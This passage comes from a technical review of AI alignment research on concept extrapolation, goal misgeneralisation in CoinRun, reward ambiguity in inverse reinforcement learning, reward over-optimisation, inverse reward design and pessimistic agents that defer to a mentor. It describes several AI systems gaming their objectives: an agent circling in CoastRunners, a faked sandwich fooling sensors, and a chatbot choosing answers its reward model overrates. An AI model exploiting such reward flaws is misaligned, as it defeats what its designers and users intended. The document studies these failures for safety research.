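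These figures assume that someone always picks the best network for each feature. Teney and colleagues also objected that DivDis and D-BAT learned only two rules, so neither would do well on the collages. Lee and colleagues later ran DivDis with four heads. It reached 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing, but only 53.4% on vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. So the objection seems partly right. DivDis can find more than two features, but in this test it largely missed the hardest one.

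### When nobody has arranged the features

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which features they wanted the networks to separate. Camelyon17 is a more realistic test, in which a classifier must recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no labelled examples. DivDis was 90.4% accurate on it, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

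Teney and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5% on the same data by replacing only the final classifier of an already trained network, so the result can't be fairly compared with that of DivDis. It shows that the network had extracted useful features that its original classifier didn't use. The best classifier for one new hospital was usually not the best for another, so choosing one still required labels from the hospital where it would be used, though fewer than 1,000 seemed to be enough.

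The improvement was smaller on chest X-rays. Many of the labelled patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in their chest, and a classifier can learn to recognise the drain. For patients without one, DivDis raised the AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues had also chosen the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required knowing in advance that drains were the problem.

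These experiments date from 2022, so they don't show how well the methods work with current pretrained models.

### Happy and sad faces

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, from the company Aligned AI, introduced a test for such methods. Every labelled image shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written on it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The unlabelled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

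Two copies of a perfect word classifier would average 75%, because they would be right about every word and half the expressions. So only scores above 75% are informative. The benchmark measures success by the smallest share of mismatched images, called the mix rate, at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and by average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

Low mix rates matter because a system should notice a new kind of case before it becomes common. DivDis finds them difficult and tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50%. This may be because its loss penalises mutual information between its heads. At 50%, the expression and the word are independent, so a head that classifies by expression and one that classifies by word have no mutual information. At 10%, the two correct classifiers give the same answer 90% of the time and have 0.53 bits of mutual information.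 The heads can reduce this only by giving different answers on ordinary images, where they should agree.

Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 out of a perfect 1 over the lower range. But the company designed the benchmark and ran the comparison itself, and it had not published the method when it announced these scores.

### Which features come apart?

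In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains what the company learned from this work, using pictures of one handwritten digit above another. Two zeros have the label "zero", and two ones have the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each picture contains hundreds. For example, the upper left curve of a zero is enough to distinguish it from a one.

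Suppose we cut both digits in each picture into quarters, and any one of the eight pieces is enough to predict the label. Then eight candidate rules fit every labelled picture. Which of these rules are worth telling apart depends on the unlabelled pictures.

| Unlabelled pictures | Groups of rules that give different answers |
|---|---|
| Only matching digits | One group of eight |
| Some with a zero above a one, or the reverse | Top pieces; bottom pieces |
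| Some with the left half of each zero joined to the right half of a one, or the reverse | Left pieces; right pieces |
| Both kinds of mismatch | Top left; top right; bottom left; bottom right |

Lee and colleagues use the same idea in their formal definition, which treats two rules as equivalent if they agree on every unlabelled case. This greatly reduces the number of alternatives to consider. It also helps a learner decide which differences to ask a person about, a problem that description length could not solve. The learner can start with the differences that affect cases it has encountered.

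But it can't find a difference that never appears in the unlabelled data, and finding a rare one barely lowers the loss, even though the rare samples may matter most. In the drinking water example, suppose half of the unlabelled samples are clear, and one sample in a thousand is clear but contains lead. If one head classifies all clear water as safe and another classifies only clear, lead-free water as safe, their mutual information is only about 0.01 bits lower than if both classified all clear water as safe.

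### Is this just clustering?

A commenter on the faces benchmark argued that it tests semi-supervised clustering, which means sorting mostly unlabelled cases into groups with help from a few labels. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify the two that match them. It could then build one classifier by labelling one of the remaining clusters "happy" and the other "sad", and a second classifier by swapping those two labels. The commenter did not expect this simple version to win, because its first step ignores the labels.

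This seems a fair description of the benchmark, where the number of features is known in advance. It also helps explain the commenter's second point, that preparing for every possible split would take more than two classifiers. Even if the expression and the word are the only features, four rules fit the labelled images.

| Rule for "happy" | Smiling, marked "SAD" | Unsmiling, marked "HAPPY" |
|---|---|---|
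| The face is smiling | happy | sad |
| The word is "HAPPY" | sad | happy |
| Both are true | sad | sad |
| At least one is true | happy | happy |

Suppose the network has found only the first two rules, but the person intended the last one. If the person labels a smiling face marked "SAD" as happy, the system will choose the expression classifier, which is wrong about every unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". Labelling one of those faces as well would show that neither classifier is right.

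With four features, as in the collages, there are 16 combinations. The labelled data cover two of them, and the other 14 can each have either label, so $2^{14}$ = 16,384 rules fit the data. Most would be very strange, but rules that require two things at once, such as "clear water without lead is safe", are often sensible.

Armstrong accepts that stopping at two classifiers reflects a human judgement about which features matter. Aligned AI also told the commenter that it meant the benchmark as a toy model of a monitoring tool for engineers who already know their subject. Finding one important alternative would be useful to them even if the tool missed others.

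### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They rewarded it only for getting the coin, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit this training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

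This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. It differs from ordinary incompetence because the agent still avoided the obstacles. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, because those levels distinguished the two goals.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found similar failures in other systems. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten example sums, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for before answering. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask something before answering".

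In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied Aligned AI's method, ACE, to the game of the same name. Their agent trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person compared a picture of success under each and chose the coin, which supplied one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen reward function. The team also tested a version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two reward functions.

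| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The paper describes this as more than a fourfold improvement, because ACE's success rate was 16.2 percentage points higher than that of the agent that always moves right, compared with 3.6 points higher for ordinary training. The ACE agent collected about a fifth more coins than the ordinarily trained agent, and it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The paper doesn't report how often an agent trained with the true reward on these levels would succeed, so it is hard to know how many misses were due to the wrong goal.

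The ordinary agent also had no practice on the new levels. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since 100,000 steps is very little compared with the 200 million in the original training. In one recorded level, the ACE agent went back for a coin while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

The failure has good independent support, because Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it before Aligned AI worked on it, and they released their code. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. ACE is proprietary, and the paper reports the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it found the two reward functions, so readers can't reproduce the result from the paper alone.

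## Why are learned reward functions harder to extrapolate than classifiers?

Learned reward functions are usually harder to correct than in the CoinRun experiment, where a person could choose between two candidates by comparing pictures of success. If a system learns from people's behaviour, even a complete record of that behaviour fits every possible reward function. An agent that optimises a reward function also looks for cases with high scores, including any that the function scores too high by mistake.

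### Any behaviour fits any reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Engineers may prefer this to copying the person's actions if the system has to outperform people or work in a new environment. But people make mistakes, so the learner has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes this as splitting a person's behaviour into a planner and a reward function. The person's policy, $\pi$, gives their action in every state. The planner, $p$, turns a reward function, $R$, into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The learner looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

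Even if a learner already knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, so that watching them for longer can't help, it can't rule out any reward function. Every reward function is consistent with $\pi$ when paired with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

Suppose a chess player falls into the same trap in every game. All the pairs below produce the same moves, but an assistant would act very differently depending on which pair's reward function it optimised.

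| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for a high reward but misses the trap | 1 for winning, −1 for losing | Help the player win |
| The same planner, negated | −1 for winning, 1 for losing | Help the player lose |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player would make, 0 for others | Repeat the player's moves, including the blunder |
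| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the player would make, 0 for others | Make any other move |
| Indifferent: makes the player's moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

Given any reward function, the negated planner, $-p$, does what $p$ would do with the negated reward function. Negating both the planner and the reward function in a pair therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, since $-p(-R) = p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because each one just restates the policy.

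An agent can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy, either. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 2. If one action is worth 1 and the other −1, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected regret of 1, while an agent that always takes the same action risks a regret of 2.

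### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

With a classifier, a simplicity prior made arbitrary exceptions unlikely, so we might hope that it would also rule out the degenerate pairs. It doesn't, because they are nearly as simple as any pair can be. As before, $K$ is the length of the shortest program. Any pair that fits the behaviour can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes a few extra bits, $a$. Turning the policy into the indifferent pair, $(p_\pi, 0)$, also takes a few extra bits, $b$. So for every pair that fits,

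$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + b \le K(p, R) + a + b.$$

The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that describes the right pair in a single symbol, but they would already have to know the right pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the pair we would consider right is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but not which part of the price was a mistake. Judgements about this also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements can change when the questions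 come in a different order.

One critic replies that the right pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, and a simplicity prior could make them far less probable. The critic adds that the argument would also count against physics, since we could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

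This seems a good objection to the claim that the simplest pair must be degenerate. But the simplest pair would be the right one only if a person's behaviour came from something close to a planner and a reward function. The shortest program for human behaviour would more likely describe a brain, which may not divide neatly into those two parts. Engineers could exclude the three degenerate pairs by hand, but other pairs almost as bad would probably take their place.

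The negated pair is a problem even if the critic is right. If each minus sign takes 5 bits, the prior favours the original pair by $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1. But this advantage depends on the description language. The negated pair could be shorter in a language where planners normally minimise a loss.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with physics. When two theories make identical predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter because either theory predicts equally well. By contrast, two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can still give an assistant opposite goals. With a classifier, we can at least get the label of a case where the candidate rules disagree, but no observation of the chess player's moves could distinguish a pair from its negation.

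### What modest assumptions about rationality can do

People routinely judge what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

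Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that in every state, people sometimes take each available action but take the best ones most often. A common model of choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and then act as well as possible, and $\beta$ controls how consistently they choose well. Skalse and Abate prove that under their fairly weak assumption, a learner using this model will find a reward function with the right optimal policies, even if people's choices follow a different formula.

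Suppose someone takes three routes home on 40%, 35% and 25% of days. With $\beta = 1$, the learner infers that the first route is worth 0.13 more than the second and 0.47 more than the third, because these are the natural logarithms of 40/35 and 40/25. These differences may be wrong, but the learner correctly ranks the best route first if the person takes it most often.

So this assumption settles the question of sign that simplicity left open. But it doesn't help with the chess player, because falling into the trap is the player's most common action at that point. A learner that relied on the assumption would conclude that the player wanted to fall into the trap. The problem arose because people's mistakes are often systematic in this way.

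The learner can identify the best policy under this weak assumption, but it needs a much more accurate model to rank all the other policies correctly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that very small errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

Suppose someone chooses tea on 50.1% of mornings and coffee on 49.9%. If moving the kettle shifts 0.2 percentage points from tea to coffee, the learner infers the opposite preference. This may not matter much if the person hardly cares which they drink, but an agent that considers only which option ranks higher would act on the inferred preference anyway. These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which more accurate models of behaviour reduced the error.

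### Same behaviour, opposite advice

The greedy pair is also consistent with the assumption that people take the best actions most often. It gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person usually does, so their usual action is the best one by definition. This does no harm in the original environment, where an agent optimising that reward would copy the person's usual actions. But the reward gives no useful guidance in a new environment where the same actions have different effects.

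Skalse and Abate study this problem, called partial identifiability, in which the data narrow the reward function down to a set but don't determine which member is correct. They describe a robot on a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. In the new environment, the floor isn't slippery, so the robot always moves in the direction it chooses.

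Here are two reward functions that fit their description.

| Actual movement | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right has an expected reward of $(1+1+1)/3 = 1$ under the first function and $(-1+2+2)/3 = 1$ under the second. Both functions give −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. They therefore produce the same behaviour, so watching the robot on this floor can't distinguish them. On the floor that isn't slippery, it is best to always go right under the first function and always go left under the second.

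A check for unfamiliar cases would not detect the problem, because the robot also moved straight right and straight left on the slippery floor. Every movement it makes in the new environment also occurred in the old one, and only the probabilities have changed.

Skalse and Abate prove that the change can be arbitrarily small. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the probabilities become 51% and 49%, the same adjustment adds 20 to the expected reward, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

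Changing how much an agent values the future has a similar effect. A discount factor, $\gamma$, multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Suppose a person can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the café and 0 for everything else. Another gives 91 for reaching the café, −100 for going home from there, and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the detour is worth 1 under both, since $91 - 0.9 \times 100 = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it is still worth 1 under the first but $91 - 95 = -4$ under the second, so an agent maximising the second would go straight home.

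The large cancelling rewards in these examples look contrived, and a preference for simplicity can help. If the true reward function is probably simple and the learner looks for a simple one, the theorems about all possible reward functions may no longer apply. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward function that depends only on the state and action, not the outcome, can't be altered in the way that caused trouble on the slippery floor. But this helps only if the true reward function has that form, which is another version of the realizability assumption.

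More varied evidence can also help. Seeing the robot once on the ordinary floor would distinguish the two functions, just as moving the coin in some CoinRun training levels distinguished the two goals. If people always act optimally, observing them in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. But if the planner is also unknown, these observations can't distinguish a reward function from its negation, because a planner that maximises the function behaves the same in every environment as one that minimises its negation.

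### Optimisation looks for the errors

An early proposal for AI alignment was to train a system on pictures of smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. Even if the system learned to care about faces in the world and not just images of them, the simplest concept that fitted the examples might include tiny molecular smiles. A classifier with this concept would work well because people don't normally show it molecular smiles, but an agent that wants as many smiles as possible has a reason to make them. A smile 20 nanometres wide is 10 million times narrower than a face 20 centimetres wide, so the same amount of matter could make about $10^{21}$ times as many.

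A more conservative concept might count only the smiles of people who are experiencing pleasure. That excludes the molecular smiles, but an agent could still satisfy it by giving everyone heroin. Although this outcome is closer to what people wanted, they would not accept it.

Taylor and colleagues quote a general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, optimising it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a program plans a drive and its reward depends only on the travel time. The program chooses the highest speed the car can reach, so the drive becomes less safe because reducing safety saves time. A variable that doesn't affect the travel time, such as the colour of the seats, can stay as it is.

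The agent can also exploit the way people judge success. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale, and a person who presses a button when there is food. A fake sandwich that weighs the right amount and fools both the camera and the person fits the training data as well as a real one. Better sensors would make this harder, but they doubt that adding more sensors would work for very capable systems.

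Armstrong and Mindermann mention a simple agent that played the racing game CoastRunners and got a high score by repeatedly crashing in circles, without finishing the course. Its designers wrote the reward function by hand, but a learned one can have loopholes too. Taylor and colleagues point out that making an agent more capable can make the outcome worse, because the agent gets better at finding loopholes.

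Classifiers have this problem when someone optimises against them, as spammers do when they rewrite their messages to get past spam filters. With a learned reward function, no outside adversary is needed, because the system's own agent optimises against it.

### Low training error and high regret

A rare mistake can do a lot of harm once an agent starts searching for high scores. Suppose a chatbot's reward model learns from 100,000 equally common kinds of answer, whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. It scores every kind correctly except one worthless kind, which it scores 10. Its average error is only 0.0001, but an agent that searches for the highest score will choose the worthless kind.

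The chatbot generates several random answers and gives the user the one with the highest score. The table shows what happens as it generates more.

| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | below 0.001 |

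Searching through more answers improves the result at first, because the reward model is nearly always right. But with enough searching, the chatbot will almost certainly generate an answer that the reward model overrates, and choose it. The learned score then keeps rising while the true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Real reward models have many errors of different sizes, so the decline needn't follow this pattern. But the 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* disagreed about unfamiliar answers, so they can't all have been right.

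A low enough training error does guarantee low regret. Let $x^*$ be the best answer, $\hat{x}$ the one with the highest learned score, $R$ the true reward and $\hat{R}$ the learned one. If every answer has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in training and the average error is $\epsilon$, then

$$R(x^*) - R(\hat{x}) \le |R(x^*) - \hat{R}(x^*)| + |\hat{R}(\hat{x}) - R(\hat{x})| \le \frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

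The first step holds because $\hat{x}$ has at least as high a learned score as $x^*$. The second holds because an error on either answer contributes at least $p_{\min}$ times its size to the average.

In the example, the bound is $0.0001 \times 100{,}000 = 10$, which is useless when the true quality is never above 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be at most one in a million. This kind of requirement can't realistically be met for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ sequences of 20 words, so at least one has a training probability of $10^{-80}$ or less.

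The same reasoning gave the limit on harm from unnatural burritos. An agent that always chooses an answer with a training probability of 1 in 100,000 has about 16.6 bits of unnaturalness, and its expected error can be 100,000 times the training average. A classifier with the same fault would misclassify one ordinary case in 100,000.

### The most probable burrito or the most burrito-like?

An agent might avoid some of these errors if it optimised something other than the score. In a comment on the burrito problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) suggested starting with a probability distribution over what it means to be a burrito. The system would then make the thing most likely to be a burrito, instead of the most burrito-like thing. He noted that this approach, like a conservative concept, depends on having a good distribution.

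The number game shows why this could produce conservative choices without a separate rule requiring them. Without the size principle, the learner gave 21 a 98.1% chance of belonging to the category, but it gave 7 more than 99.9%, because two of the narrower rules also include 7. A system picking the most probable new member would therefore pick 7 over 21, even though it assigns those narrower rules low probability.

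Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also worked on the screwdriver example, replied that the two approaches might differ. Suppose all the positive examples are fresh burritos and all the negative ones are stale. A system that maximises the probability of "burrito" might remove every trace of staleness, then continue in the same direction beyond any real burrito. The system might correct for this by considering the hypothesis that a burrito can be too fresh, but Yudkowsky did not think it obvious that it would.

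The result depends on whether the rules give definite answers or probabilities. Suppose the good examples have a freshness of about 70 on some scale, and the system could make a burrito with a freshness of 100. It considers two rules.

| Rule | Its probability | Chance that 70 is a burrito | Chance that 100 is a burrito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresher is better | 97% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Burritos can be too fresh | 3% | 99% | 1% |
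| Weighted average | | 95.1% | 96.9% |

The system chooses 100, although it assigns some probability to the second rule, which would exclude 100. That probability is so low that the small gain under the first rule outweighs the large loss under the second. If it were above about 4.8%, the system would choose 70.

Yudkowsky described a more extreme possibility, in which a system might learn to predict how people classify burritos, then find a strange object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain that it is one. That object would have the highest probability of being labelled "burrito", but would be nothing like a typical burrito. The problem is with the distribution, which defines a burrito as whatever people would call one. The example is therefore consistent with Christiano's condition that the distribution has to be good, but it also shows how much depends on that condition.

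Yudkowsky acknowledged that a system with enough imagination might become conservative by trying to satisfy many hypotheses at once, and that maximising the average might be enough in practice. For systems not far beyond human ability, he thought building in conservatism directly might be easier. In the freshness example, satisfying both hypotheses means choosing 70, which has at least a 95% chance of being a burrito under either one. A freshness of 100 has only a 1% chance under the second hypothesis.

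## How should an agent act when candidate rewards disagree?

The freshness example compared maximising the average across hypotheses with looking for something that satisfies all of them. An agent with several candidate reward functions has the same choice, and sometimes it can also ask a person. But often its designer has written down just one reward function, so the agent first has to work out the alternatives.

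### The written reward as evidence

A proxy reward is the reward function that someone wrote down or trained, rather than the one they intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the proxy as evidence about the intended reward. Designers choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind, so it is evidence about the intended reward only in those environments.

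In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect it to meet lava, so her reward function has no penalty for lava. A robot that takes this function literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it produces good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

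$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(k\,E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is the list of true weights for features such as grass and lava, $\tilde w$ is the list the designer wrote, and $\tilde M$ is the environment they had in mind. $\xi$ is the robot's route in that environment when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along the route. The expectation is therefore the true reward for the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces. $k$ represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.

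Suppose Alice's environment has one dirt route and one grass route, and the robot takes whichever the proxy favours. If the dirt route is really worth 2 more and $k = 1$, Alice is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to write a proxy that favours dirt as one that favours grass. A proxy that favours dirt is therefore good evidence that she prefers dirt. But the environment has no lava, so a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. Alice was equally likely to write this proxy whether lava is harmless or terrible, so seeing it doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

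This works only if the robot knows which environments Alice considered. If she had thought about lava and left out the penalty because the robot is fireproof, the robot should treat the missing penalty as intentional.

The method also relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. It assumes that designers are reasonably good at choosing rewards for familiar environments, which rules out the negated planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model of designers' errors doesn't allow for systematic biases.

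### The lava experiment

The team tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of squares with different terrain. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In one version, the robot could detect each type of terrain directly, including lava. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

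In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. The proxy came either from a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or from a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

The researchers measured how often robots entered lava. In the simple versions, robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning reliably avoided it, while robots that took the proxy literally often entered it. The method also worked with the linear formula, although nobody had given the robot a concept of lava. All the robots did much worse with the classifier, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot evaluated the square.

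These are small simulations in which the researchers supplied the proxies themselves, so they don't show how well the method interprets rewards written by real designers. The method also needs the true reward function to be close to one that the robot considers, which is a form of realizability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear reward functions, and they note that probably none of these would be right if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values.

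### Averaging, planning for the worst or asking

A robot that maximises expected reward over all the candidate reward functions behaves as if it had a single reward function with their average weights. If the possible weights for lava average out to zero, the robot treats lava as harmless, so being uncertain about lava isn't enough to make the robot avoid it.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route with a penalty of 10 or a short route across lava. The short route's penalty is 6 if lava is harmless (60% probability), 8 if it is mildly bad (38%) and 106 if it is terrible (2%). For a penalty of 1, the robot can also ask a person how bad lava is before choosing a route.

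| Response | Lava harmless | Lava mildly bad | Lava terrible | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the candidates and take the short route | 6 | 8 | 106 | 8.76 |
| Plan for the worst case and take the safe route | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 7 | 9 | 11 | 7.84 |

Asking has the lowest expected cost, and it would still be better than averaging if the question cost anything less than 1.92. But a strict worst-case planner would not ask, because asking costs 11 if lava is terrible, while the safe route never costs more than 10. A planner would ask only if it gave the probabilities some weight.

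Averaging is very sensitive to the small probability that lava is terrible. If that probability rose from 2% to more than about 3.2%, and the other two possibilities stayed in the same ratio to each other, the robot would take the safe route. In inverse reward design, that probability comes entirely from the prior, because the proxy contains no evidence about lava.

Worst-case planning is less sensitive to the exact probability, but it also makes the robot avoid good things it hasn't seen before, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this problem.

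### Why the worst case needs a common zero

A reward function represents preferences between options, so adding the same amount to every option's reward doesn't change how it ranks them. But when there are several candidate reward functions, doing this to just one of them can change which option has the best worst case.

Suppose we add 100 to both costs under the "harmless" candidate, so that the safe route costs 110 and the short route costs 106. The short route still costs 4 less under that candidate. But the highest possible cost is now 110 for the safe route and 106 for the short one, so the worst-case planner drives through the lava. A planner that averages over the candidates still chooses the same route as before, because the expected cost of both routes rises by 60.

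To compare worst cases, we therefore have to choose one outcome and give it the same value under every candidate. If we give the safe route a cost of zero under all three, the short route costs −4, −2 or 96. The planner will then leave the safe route only for one that is at least as good under every candidate, so the outcome we set to zero is in effect the agent's default.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points. If the robot's starting position is given a value of zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. In their experiment, the best reference point was the average mix of features from training, which encourages the robot to do what it would have done in training. They think this worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

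They also found that taking the worst case separately for each square was much more reliable than taking it for a whole route. The robot used a limited sample of candidate reward functions. A single worst case for the route required one sampled function to penalise both lava and a different hazard, whereas separate worst cases also worked if different functions penalised each one.

Even with a common zero, averaging needs a common unit. If we doubled all the costs under the "terrible" candidate, the safe route's advantage under that candidate would rise from 96 to 192. The average would then favour the safe route by 0.68 instead of the short one by 1.24.

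### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a mentor, which is a person or a trusted policy that can act in the agent's place. Their agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any action. At each step, it does the following:

1. Take the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, $\beta$.
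2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate the reward that this mentor would get in this world.
4. Let the mentor act if that reward exceeds the worst-case value from step 2 by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy.

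If we apply the first two steps to the lava example with $\beta = 0.95$, the "harmless" and "mildly bad" candidates are enough, because they have a total probability of 98%. The worst cost of the short route is then 8, so the agent takes that route. With $\beta = 0.99$, the agent also has to consider "terrible", so it takes the safe route.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about any event $E$ that has not happened before:

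$$P(\text{the agent causes } E \text{ before it has ever happened}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, $\mu$. A doomsday model makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. The agent's initial probability for this model is $c_E$ times $w(\mu)$.

The two models make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no observation before then can change this ratio. If $\beta$ is high enough for the agent to take the doomsday model into account, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will therefore choose a policy with a higher worst-case value if there is one, and defer to the mentor if there isn't.

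The doomsday model has the same form as "all emeralds are grue". A simplicity prior makes such models improbable, so $\beta$ has to be very close to 1. Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 10% and describing $E$ takes 10 extra bits, so that $c_E = 1/1{,}024$. Then $\beta$ has to be just over 99.9999% to keep the probability of causing $E$ below 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent starts could raise the probability of the true model.

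The guarantee holds without anyone defining the bad event $E$ in advance, but the true world-model must be among those the agent considers, and a program must be able to recognise $E$ within time and memory limits related to those for the world-models. The result about matching the mentor also assumes that the agent considers the mentor's actual policy and that real rewards never fall to zero. It doesn't establish how long learning will take, and the full method is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models.

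The theorem also does not distinguish between harmful and beneficial events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid producing a new cure. If the mentor has already caused an event, the agent may cause it again.

The agent can still do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose the better action more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$.

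In a less technical forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) says he isn't sure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for us to be confident of its safety. He adds that practical approximations may lose the guarantees.

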